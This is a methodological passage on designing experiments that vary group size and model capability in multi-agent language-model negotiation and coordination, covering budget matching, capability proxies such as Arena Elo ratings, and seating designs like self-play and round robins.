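Paliskara and colleagues also fitted a regression to the communicating teams' games. The lower scores of larger teams were associated with lower participation, later starts and, above all, tokens used on jobs that never finished. These are plausible causes, but a hard scenario could also lead agents to waste tokens, so the regression can't rule out that the scenarios differed in difficulty.

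Better evidence comes from adding a team lead, an extra agent that directs the others and has no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead outscored teams without one at every size, by 13 to 57 points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator when there were four and eight users. That comparison favours the lead, which was told to spend the budget "where it does the most good per token", while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. But teams with and without a lead faced the same kinds of scenarios, so difficulty alone can't explain why the leaderless teams did so badly.

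The rules for delivering messages can also affect the results. In a third environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people placed a shared food order or booked a trip through their agents, and one person made a special request. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed games, but it had the request in its context only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 games and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the request was honoured in 73% of games, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block. The failures were partly due to timing, but a researcher who saw only the final orders could have blamed group size or selfishness.

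### From 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic gave every group the same task to avoid the problem of different scenarios. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a *pull request*, a proposed change that takes effect only once somebody merges it into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents.

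The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Measuring merges alone would have made agents that avoided one another look like good collaborators. The finished games were bad in every case, so the experiment is better evidence of how the agents worked together than of what they achieved by doing so.

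Changing the number of agents changes other conditions too, even when the task is the same. Each agent had its own virtual machine for the full 12 hours, so 80 agents had about eight times as much computing capacity as 10. Each of the 80 also had one-eighth as much of the game to work on, which makes conflicting changes more likely.

Copies of one model also tend to act alike. When 30 agents started at the same moment in an early version of the experiment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents that had no way to coordinate flooded a shared queue with job requests. The system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests made in one run. Copies of a model therefore don't act as independent players, and their similar mistakes can do more damage as the group grows.

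A simpler experiment changes little besides the number of agents. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study by De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent chose between two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw the others' current choices and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds. The largest group that could reach consensus was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest size tested. Going by these limits, all four models would reach consensus in a test with 20 agents, but Llama 3 70B would fail in a test with 50. The agents had nothing to gain or lose, so the experiment measures how strongly they follow a majority rather than how well they bargain.

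### Matching the computing budget

More agents usually make more calls to the model, and extra calls can improve results even if the agents never communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% for five agents that debated the question, and 74.7% for a majority vote among five answers taken before any debate. Debate therefore looks helpful when compared only with a single answer, even though it was less accurate than a vote that uses fewer calls.

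In the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed, a group of agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times. *PACE* lists six resources that a researcher might match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. Researchers can't match all six at once, so they should choose which ones to match before looking at the results.

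The largest budget-matched comparison is the Google-led study of 260 configurations, which appeared first as the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) and then as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. It covers nine models and six benchmarks, including financial analysis, software engineering and planning in Minecraft. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents reporting to an orchestrator, agents debating as peers, and a hybrid of the last two. The agents share a goal in every task, so the study is about teamwork, not negotiation.

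Teams' results ranged from 81% better than a single agent's (on financial analysis with an orchestrator) to 70% worse (on planning with separate agents). On average, teams did 0.3% worse. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can research at the same time, while each step of a plan depends on the one before.

Every arrangement had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The single agent took 7.2 turns, or about 670 tokens per turn, and the hybrid team took 44.3, or about 110 tokens per turn. A team could therefore do worse because it has fewer tokens per turn as well as because it coordinates poorly. Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent's budget becomes too small beyond three or four agents. Their test of one to nine agents supports this only partly, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

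### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also report a capability threshold: adding agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks and to hurt when it succeeds on more. They derive it from a regression that predicts performance from the number of agents, the single agent's success rate, the product of the two and several other factors. The coefficient is +0.040 for the number of agents and −0.236 for the product. The two effects cancel when the single agent's success rate, in standardised units, reaches

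0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17

which the researchers convert to about 45%.

This calculation is fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the +0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be much lower or higher. The −0.236 is also not statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark. The regression data include only one to four agents, so the threshold mainly helps in deciding whether to use a small team, not how large a group should be.

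The word "capability" is also questionable. A single agent can succeed on 60% of tasks because the model is strong or because the tasks are easy, and the threshold doesn't distinguish between the two. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to give models of different strength the same tasks and measure their strength on other tasks.

In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help. But each combination had only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The published version calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Adding two benchmarks also seems to have weakened the regression. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, reported that the regression explained 51% of the variation in performance in an earlier version with 180 configurations, compared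 with 37% in cross-validation for the full set.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% threshold on customer-service tasks with a simulated customer. They compared one agent with a team of three, giving both the same limit on the tokens they could write. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and task type and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the threshold predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team was at a disadvantage because its planning agent never saw the tool descriptions. The results are therefore better evidence against applying the 45% threshold everywhere than against teams in general.

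Yang and Shi also point out that chance can make strong agents seem to gain less from teams, even when capability has no effect. The benefit of a team is its score minus the single agent's score, so it looks smaller when the single agent scores high by luck. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's capability on different types of task. The relationship they found was too uncertain to tell whether stronger models gain less.

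### Separating group size from difficulty

Copying the whole game adds agents without making the items scarcer. Suppose four agents play the three-item game with two agents for each list of values and two copies of each item, and nobody gains from a second copy of the same item. The best total is 30, which is still 7.5 per agent. The compatibility ratio is still 0.75, and its lowest possible value is still 0.5 because the supply has grown with the group. If four agents capture a smaller share of the best total than two do, the cause could be the longer conversation or the extra coalitions, but not greater scarcity.

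To test the effect of conversation length, the researcher could pad a two-agent conversation with irrelevant messages until it is as long as the four-agent one. If the pair's score then falls by the same amount, length is probably the main cause.

Another control is to have one agent with all the information solve every scenario. Anthropic did this in an experiment where groups of four agents had to choose between two options and each agent held some of the facts. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models 17% to 36% of the time. The decision was therefore easy given all the facts, and the groups went wrong in sharing or using them.

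In a sweep over group size, this single-agent baseline has to be run at every size. Suppose the single agent's score falls from 90% to 70% between the small and large scenarios, while the group's falls from 80% to 40%. About 20 points of the group's 40-point drop then seem to come from the larger scenarios being harder, and only the other 20 suggest trouble working together. This split is approximate, because a single agent managing sixteen people's requests has more to keep track of than one managing four.

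The researcher should also state how many agents the task needs. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks with explicit requirements, such as several agents having to act at the same moment to lift an object. If lifting it always takes two agents, a group of ten has eight to spare, but if it takes every agent, one idle agent blocks the group. Raising the group size from two to ten could therefore make the task easier or much harder, depending on whether the requirement grows too.

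Groups of different sizes should also have the same opportunity to succeed when they are compared. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws together and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned section alone. With Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The cooperating agents found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of their 266 were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. When Anthropic counted only the parts that both had searched, the two groups found a similar number of flaws per token.

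## Putting capability on a scale

Capability, unlike the number of agents, has no natural unit, so studies that vary it use a *capability proxy*, a number that stands in for a model's general ability. The table compares six proxies, including search depth, which applies only to game-playing programs.

| Proxy | What it measures | Unit and error | What else changes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena rating | How often people prefer a model's chat answers | Elo points, mostly ±4 to ±15 | Writing style, developer, release date |
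| Composite benchmark index | Average score on tests of knowledge, maths or coding | Percentage points, about ±4 for one 500-question test | Training data, developer, release date |
| Parameter count | Number of adjustable values in the neural network | Billions, exact if published | Speed, cost, formatting errors |
| Release tier | The developer's label, such as flagship or small | Ordered labels with no unit or margin of error | Training method, safety tuning, price |
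| Reasoning budget | How much the model may write before it answers | Tokens, exact as a limit but not as a record of use | Response time, cost |
| Search depth | How much a program looks ahead before each move | Moves ahead or positions examined, exact | Response time, cost |

### What a rating gap predicts

LMArena, now renamed Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

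expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. For a model 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25 and the expected score is 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

The formula is easier to understand if each player has a *strength*:

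expected score = own strength / (own strength + opponent's strength)

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from pairwise results. A 100-point lead corresponds to 1.78 times the opponent's strength.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. That 25-point gap gives Gemini an expected score of only 54% against Claude. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, still has an expected score of 22% against Gemini.

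Ratings are also uncertain. Arena reports margins of about 5 points for models with more than 50,000 votes and about 13 points for models with around 3,000. It uses these margins to calculate the best and worst rank each model could have. One model in 24th place, with 2,974 votes, could be anywhere from 9th to 48th. If a sweep uses neighbouring models on the leaderboard as steps in capability, they could easily be in the wrong order.

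Ratings can change even when the models stay the same. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had produced the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases but warned that scores could shift slightly. Researchers should therefore take all their ratings from the same day.

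### Chat preference and bargaining skill

A chat rating may not rank models by bargaining skill, because Arena's voters judge how much they like an answer. An agreeable tone may win votes without raising an agent's payoff, and may even lower it if the model also concedes too readily.

Arena's prompts also differ from negotiation tasks. When Arena introduced a category for expert-level questions, only 5.5% of prompts qualified. Claude Opus 4.6 has a rating of 1,503 at its high reasoning setting and 1,496 in its other entry, which predicts an expected score of 51% for the higher-rated entry. Reasoning could matter far more in a negotiation with five issues and hundreds of possible deals, and the chat rating would not measure that difference.

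Elo also requires every comparison to end in a win, a loss or a tie. In the three-item game, an agent that gets 7 points to its partner's 3 would win, while one that gets 7.5 points to its partner's 7.5 would only tie, although the second agent earned more. Zhu and colleagues instead fit their rating model to the payoffs from negotiations.

These are reasons to check the proxy, but they don't show that it fails. A newer model may well be better at both chat and bargaining. If the researcher gets the same result with Arena ratings and with another proxy, the objection is much weaker.

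### Benchmark scores and release tiers

Test scores track bargaining results more closely. *The Automated but Risky Game* combined three measures of bargaining results into one score per model. This score correlated at 0.93 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at 0.87 with MATH, a set of mathematics problems. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.) *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) also found that models with higher test scores generally did better in a buying and selling game.

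These correlations do not show that the abilities these tests measure cause better bargaining. Models with high MMLU scores are often newer and larger, and their developers may have trained them more on dialogue. In the buying and selling game, strong models such as GPT-4o responded less to the personalities they were assigned. A sweep that used such personalities could therefore affect weaker models more than stronger ones.

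Averaging several test scores into one index can hide differences in the ability that a game needs. A model that scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in dialogue has the same index as one with the scores reversed. The first would probably do better in a game with many numerical issues, and the second in one that depends on working out what a partner wants. Reporting the separate scores alongside the index lets readers see these differences.

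Release tiers suit a more practical question, such as what happens when one person's agent runs on a flagship model and another's on a small one. Project Deal made this comparison with Claude Opus and Haiku. But comparing tiers does not show why the flagship did better, since the two models may also differ in training, tone and safety tuning. For example, a model whose training discourages bluffing may earn less without being less capable.

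Tiers are even harder to compare between companies, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that results depended on the provider as well as the tier. Price doesn't reliably indicate capability either. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5 but scores 5 points lower on Arena.

### Power laws in board games

Capability was easier to put on a scale in board games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes to play Connect Four and Pentago. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and chooses each move by searching possible continuations, guided by a neural network.

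Their agents' Elo ratings rose by a roughly constant amount each time the network grew tenfold. Since Elo is a logarithm of strength, this means that strength follows a *power law*:

strength ∝ (number of parameters)^0.88

Playing strength grew with the number of parameters to the power of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so an agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent has an expected score of about 65%. This holds only when training time is not the bottleneck. For agents with the best network size for their training budget, strength grew with training compute to the power of 0.55, so an agent with ten times its opponent's compute has an expected score of 78%.

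The trend stopped when the largest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays the game perfectly, because extra parameters could no longer help. A negotiation has a similar ceiling once agents capture all the available surplus, so a flat curve at that point is not evidence that capability has stopped mattering.

Another way to make such a program stronger is to give it more search steps per move. To build a tougher opponent in Pentago, Neumann and Gros gave their best agent ten times as many steps, along with a database of perfect early moves. Changing only the number of steps leaves the trained network unchanged, which avoids the confounds of training a new one. The closest equivalent for a language model is its reasoning budget.

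Elo ratings can also be easier to predict than raw scores. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents for two single-player games and rated them by comparing which agent scored higher in the same environment. Ratings rose by about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for every tenfold increase in training computation. They used this trend to predict the results of runs up to 100 times larger, which they could not do reliably with average scores. But in one of the games, the best network size did not rise steadily, so there can be local reversals even when the overall trend is smooth.

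### Why greater capability can backfire

In Connect Four and Pentago, one player's win is the other's loss, so a stronger player wins more. The effect of capability is less straightforward in games with shared interests. In *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, Handina and Mazumdar (2024) prove that a player can sometimes get a better equilibrium by using a less expressive model, meaning one that can represent a narrower range of strategies.

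Their theorem covers two-player games that meet certain smoothness conditions and have exactly one Nash equilibrium. If another outcome would make both players better off than that equilibrium, a player can always raise its payoff at the new equilibrium by giving up some of its own strategies, because the other player adjusts to the restriction.

A similar effect appears in Yao and colleagues' Cournot game, where the price rises with the total that both agents buy. In equilibrium, each buys 5 units and earns 25. If agent 1 must buy at least 7.5 units and agent 2 knows this, agent 2's best response is to buy 3.75. Agent 1 then earns 28.1 and agent 2 earns 14.1. Agent 1 gains from having fewer options, but their combined earnings fall from 50 to about 42.

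The theorem does not apply to zero-sum games, where no outcome can make both players better off, so it is consistent with Neumann and Gros's results. It also does not predict that larger language models will bargain badly, because it assumes that players reach equilibrium, and a larger model does not simply have a longer list of strategies. Finding a helpful restriction may also require knowing the other player's payoffs. The theorem does rule out the assumption that more capability must always help, so a sweep needs at least three levels of capability to detect a rise followed by a fall.

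### A ladder within one family

Comparing several sizes of one developer's model removes many differences in training and style. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) does this with three model families in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers bargain over prices, and a program then decides which of the agreed deals go ahead. An agent scores zero on any day it has no deal. The table shows carriers' average daily margin over the standard price for the route and shippers' average daily profit, both in dollars over 40 days.

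| Family and role | 1–1.5 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 70–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, carrier | −18 | −113 | 25 |
| Qwen, carrier | −64 | −136 | −21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, carrier | −65 | −88 | −0.4 |
| Llama, shipper | 3 | 549 | 1,264 |
| Qwen, shipper | 463 | 407 | 909 |
| DeepSeek-R1, shipper | 380 | 585 | 4 |

The middle-sized model in every family did worst as a carrier. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rule, because the smallest models more often failed to get a deal, and no deal scores zero, which is better than a loss. But the pattern remains after dividing each margin by the share of days with a deal. The smallest Qwen model lost about $80 per completed deal and the middle one $136.

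The largest DeepSeek-R1 model got a deal on only 2.5% of days because it was slow. Its responses took about 92 seconds on average on the researchers' computer, which had a single graphics card, and the limit was 90 seconds. Faster hardware or a longer limit could have produced a very different result. Averaged over the three families, shipper profits rise smoothly with model size, from 282 to 512 to 721, but this is weak evidence of a scaling law because the last figure averages in both the best result in the table and one close to zero.

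The three Llama models came from releases 3.2, 3.1 and 3.3, so even this ladder did not vary size alone. Smaller models also tended to make more formatting errors. The smallest Llama produced a valid answer on its first attempt about 30% of the time, while the largest did so 68% of the time as a carrier and 98% as a shipper.

Results from comparing model sizes within one family may not hold for other families, and the comparison usually covers only a few sizes. This method also leaves out many of the models that people would most want to test, because developers of leading commercial models often do not publish parameter counts.

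### Payoff and running cost in five games

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, compared ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from four families. Every model played every other in five games, with 300 single-round runs per pairing. Besides Cournot, the games were

- Chicken, where each player dares or yields and both lose badly if both dare
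- Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields
- Stag Hunt, where cooperation pays most but is risky if the partner does not cooperate
- a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true value.

Larger models earned only slightly more, with an overall correlation of 0.37 between size and payoff. The correlation was highest in Cournot (0.66) and much lower in games such as Colonel Blotto (0.24) and Stag Hunt (0.12). With only ten models, these estimates are imprecise, and a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

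Results within a single model family were even less regular. The table shows payoffs on a scale from 0 to 100 for three sizes of Granite 4.1, all from one release, and two sizes of Qwen3.5.

| Game | Granite 3B | Granite 8B | Granite 30B | Qwen 9B | Qwen 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 87.5 | 69.6 | 87.3 | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| Colonel Blotto | 50.6 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
| Cournot | 26.0 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 23.2 | 42.0 |
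| Stag Hunt | 74.3 | 65.6 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Vickrey auction | 74.3 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 71.4 |

The smallest of the three Granite models scored highest in all five games, although it clearly beat both others only in Cournot. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one in four games. The effect of model size in one family therefore did not predict its effect in the other.

Part of the difference comes from what the models tend to do. Granite 8B dared in 96% of Chicken rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. In Cournot, the Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively and most Granite and Mistral models held back. An aggressive agent can profit from a partner that holds back, so a higher payoff does not mean the agent created more value. The smallest Granite did well in the auction by always bidding its true value.

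Once Mammadli and colleagues included running costs, larger models did worse, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and *net gain*. They rescaled payoff and cost to run from 0 to 1 and gave them equal weight:

net gain = (payoff + 1 − cost) / 2

The cheapest model has a cost of 0 and the most expensive a cost of 1. If the cheapest earns a payoff of 0.7 and the most expensive 0.9, their net gains are 0.85 and 0.45. The formula gives the full range of model prices the same weight as the full range of payoffs, whatever the stakes. That may suit millions of tiny automated trades, but in a negotiation over thousands of dollars it would let a difference of a few cents outweigh a much better deal. The correlation with payoff alone is therefore a better guide to capability. Net gain helps a buyer only if the weights match the real costs and stakes.

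The models in this study chose moves without talking to each other, so the results don't measure persuasion. The researchers detected more differences between models as they added runs, up to about 150 per pairing. By contrast, they say, ordinary question-answering tests often give stable results after about five repeats.

### One model at several reasoning budgets

Giving the same model a larger reasoning budget keeps its developer, training data and safety tuning constant. But the budget is only a limit, and a model may stop early or fail to follow the setting. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues asked the DeepSeek-R1 models to turn off their reasoning when playing shippers, but response times did not fall. Researchers should therefore record how many tokens the model wrote.

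In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents gain from extra tokens on tasks such as programming contests and making code run faster. They recorded each agent's best solution so far at many token budgets, compared these solutions in pairs and calculated an Elo rating for each budget.

They compared this *Elo-per-token* curve with a simple alternative, which is to start again from scratch several times and keep the best attempt. Suppose one side makes *n* independent attempts and the other makes *m*. Each of the *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first side wins with probability

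*n* / (*n* + *m*)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths *n* and *m*. The rating gap is therefore 400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*), so making ten times as many attempts adds exactly 400 points. This holds for any task if the attempts are independent, use equal resources and never tie.

Liu and colleagues tested four coding agents on 14 problems, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Several agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than that in the combined results. On a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points (an expected score of 82%) and ten short sessions by 355 points (89%).

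Negotiators cannot use this strategy directly, because they can't replay a conversation and keep the best deal. An agent can draft several offers in private, but it has no program to check which one the partner would accept. The 400-point rate is therefore not a target for bargaining agents. The result is still a reason to test several budgets in a sweep, spaced by multiples such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, since the benefit of extra reasoning can change as the budget grows.

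Elo also discards the size of each win. An agent that always earns one point more than its rival gets the same rating as one that always earns ten more. Results from a sweep over reasoning budgets should therefore include payoffs and joint efficiency alongside any ratings.

The main drawback of this design is that it covers a narrower range of capability. More reasoning may help a model calculate, but it does not give a small model the knowledge of a larger one. It also takes longer, so it can worsen a model's results if the game has a time limit.

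### Testing the game's arithmetic and planning alone

The most specific proxy is a solo test based on the game. In the three-item game, the researcher would show the model both agents' values and ask it to calculate each payoff, find the division with the highest total and reject any offer below an agent's outside option. The model's score is the percentage of scenarios it solves over repeated attempts. Yao, Zou and Hawkins used a similar test to remove scenarios that any of their models failed to solve, but a researcher could instead keep the scores and use them as a capability scale.

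Testing each model alone can help explain a difference in payoffs. If two models solve 95% of scenarios alone and one still earns much more when bargaining, arithmetic is an unlikely cause. If they solve 95% and 60%, the weaker model may be losing points through arithmetic errors, however well it negotiates. The solo test should use different scenarios from the negotiation, so that a model that happens to do well on one set of numbers does not benefit twice.

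The test gives up breadth by leaving out persuasion, trust and working out what a partner wants. A score from one game also has no clear meaning in another. Strong models may solve every scenario, in which case the test can't rank them. Harder scenarios can separate some of them again, but those differences are relevant only if the negotiation requires the same harder calculations.

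## Choosing who plays whom

After putting the models on a scale, the researcher has to decide which of them takes each seat. There are four common designs.

| Design | Who fills the seats | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of one model | How well does a group do when everyone uses this model? |
| Focal agent | One agent whose model changes, among others that stay the same | How much does one user gain from a better model? |
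| Round robin | Every model meets every other | Which models do best against this set of rivals? |
| Mixed population | Two or more models in set proportions | What happens as a stronger model spreads? |

### Upgrading one agent or everyone

Suppose two agents using an old model average 6 points each in the three-item game, and two new models come out. One is better at trading and finds exchanges that the old model misses. The other bargains harder, so it takes more from a weaker partner but often fails to reach a deal with a copy of itself. In the table, the upgraded agent's payoff comes first.

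| Who upgrades | Better trader | Harder bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| One agent | 7.5 and 6 | 7.5 and 4.5 |
| Both agents | 7.5 and 7.5 | 5 and 5 |

An agent that upgrades alone gains 1.5 points whether the new model is a better trader or a harder bargainer, so a focal-agent test that recorded only that agent's payoff could not distinguish the two models. Self-play can distinguish them because, when both agents upgrade, each agent's payoff rises by 1.5 with the better trader and falls by 1 with the harder bargainer.

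But switching to the harder bargainer raises a user's payoff whichever model the partner uses, from 6 to 7.5 against the old model and from 4.5 to 5 against the new one. Self-play alone would miss this incentive. The users are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each has a reason to upgrade but both end up worse off if both do.

In a large mixed population where agents meet at random and half use the harder bargainer, those agents average 6.25 points and the rest average 5.25. Once more than 60% have upgraded, even the upgraded agents earn less than the 6 points everyone earned before anyone upgraded. To show this, researchers have to report each model's payoff at each proportion, as well as the overall average.

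Real rankings also differ between designs. In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues had 13 models negotiate a job offer in self-play. Claude Opus 4.5 came 11th, capturing 80.0% of the largest possible surplus. Pairs of business-school students captured 87.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in cross-play on two other cases with several issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last in self-play and fifth in cross-play.

This comparison is imperfect because the two designs used different cases and different scores. Self-play measured total surplus, while cross-play measured each model's share of it. Still, Claude also came first in the cross-play case most similar to the self-play one, another job offer, when that case was analyzed alone. The leading models' margins of error overlap, so Claude's exact rank is uncertain.

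### When copies meet

In self-play, replacing the model also replaces every partner, which confounds the effects of the two changes. Copies share habits, which can help them coordinate or lead them into the same mistake. An agent may also reason that a copy of itself will make the same choice.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both players are certain to make the same choice, each scores higher when both cooperate than when both defect. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, which does not include what the partner does. Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what the partner will do.

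In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models that their partner in a single-round prisoner's dilemma was anywhere from 0% to 100% similar to them, and collected ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at 60% to 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely about the players' combined payoff, so the cooperation does not look like generosity.

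Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium. An agent that considers switching from cooperation to defection assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability *b*. Take the game in which mutual cooperation pays 7, mutual defection pays 3, and defecting against a cooperator pays 11. The expected payoff from switching is

3*b* + 11 × (1 − *b*)

When *b* is at least 0.5, this is no better than 7, so mutual cooperation is stable. The definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium if *b* is 0, while if *b* is 1 the players choose whatever is best for the group.

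The effect also depends on group size. If nine partners each independently match an agent's choice with probability 0.9, all nine match it only 39% of the time. In the experiments, similarity raised cooperation much less with more than two players. When a self-play sweep increases group size, cooperation could therefore fall partly because agents have less reason to expect everyone to act alike.

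Copies of a model do not automatically cooperate with each other. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Agents cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. Cooperation depended on the expected match between decisions, whether or not the partner was the same model. The confound arises when agents learn or guess that their partner thinks as they do, and hiding the models' names may not prevent it.

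Self-play is a particular problem for capability sweeps. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. If that carries over to behaviour, cooperation in self-play could rise with capability for a reason that doesn't apply when models play different models. One control is to pair each model both with a copy and with a different model of similar capability, using the same prompt. The difference between the two results gives a rough estimate of the effect of playing a copy. That effect could be positive or negative, since mixed pairs did better than same-model pairs under strong conflict in Yao, Zou and Hawkins's resource game.

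### One agent among strangers

The 2024 Concordia Contest tested whether agents could cooperate with partners they had never met. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of text-based simulation (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). These included merchants haggling over fruit and workers deciding whether to strike for higher wages, where a strike works only if enough of them join.

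Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams supplied only the scaffold. This kept teams with more money from winning with a stronger model. A capability sweep would instead put different models in the same scaffold.

The organisers used two kinds of scenario. In *visitor* scenarios, one submitted agent joined a majority of background players, who followed strategies such as stubbornness or conditional cooperation. In *resident* scenarios, copies of the submitted agent were the majority. The visitor design is close to a pure focal-agent test. The resident design tests both how well an agent plays with unfamiliar agents and how well it plays with copies of itself, so a model that does well only as a resident may be good only at playing with its copies.

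On 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, the average score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had tuned their agents to familiar partners. A focal-agent sweep carries the same risk if the researcher develops the prompts by testing them against the partners used in the final test.

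### Swapping seats and replaying scenarios

A model's role can affect its share of the surplus as much as a large difference in skill. In one PieArena case, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job. Zhu and colleagues estimate that two equally skilled models would split the surplus about 62 to 38 because of their roles alone. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 would get about 72% in the better role and only 50% in the worse one.

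It takes four games per scenario for two models to cover both roles and both speaking orders. Six models can fill six seats in 720 ways, but six games put every model in every seat once if each model moves one seat along after each game. Every model would then always speak right after the same rival, so the researcher should shuffle the speaking order separately. If only the focal agent's model changes, six games per scenario put that agent in every seat.

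The researcher should also replay each scenario with only the focal agent's model changed, then subtract the two scores. Suppose the old model scores 9 in an easy scenario and 3 in a hard one, while the new model scores 10 and 4. The new model gained a point in both, but this is easy to miss when comparing the averages of 6 and 7, because each model's scores differ by 6 points between scenarios. Pairing the games only controls how they start, because the conversations diverge as soon as the two models write different messages.

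### Turning results into ratings

A round robin of 13 models produces results for 78 pairs, which most readers want summarized as a ranking. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once finds the strengths that make those results most likely. Chess-style Elo instead updates ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games.

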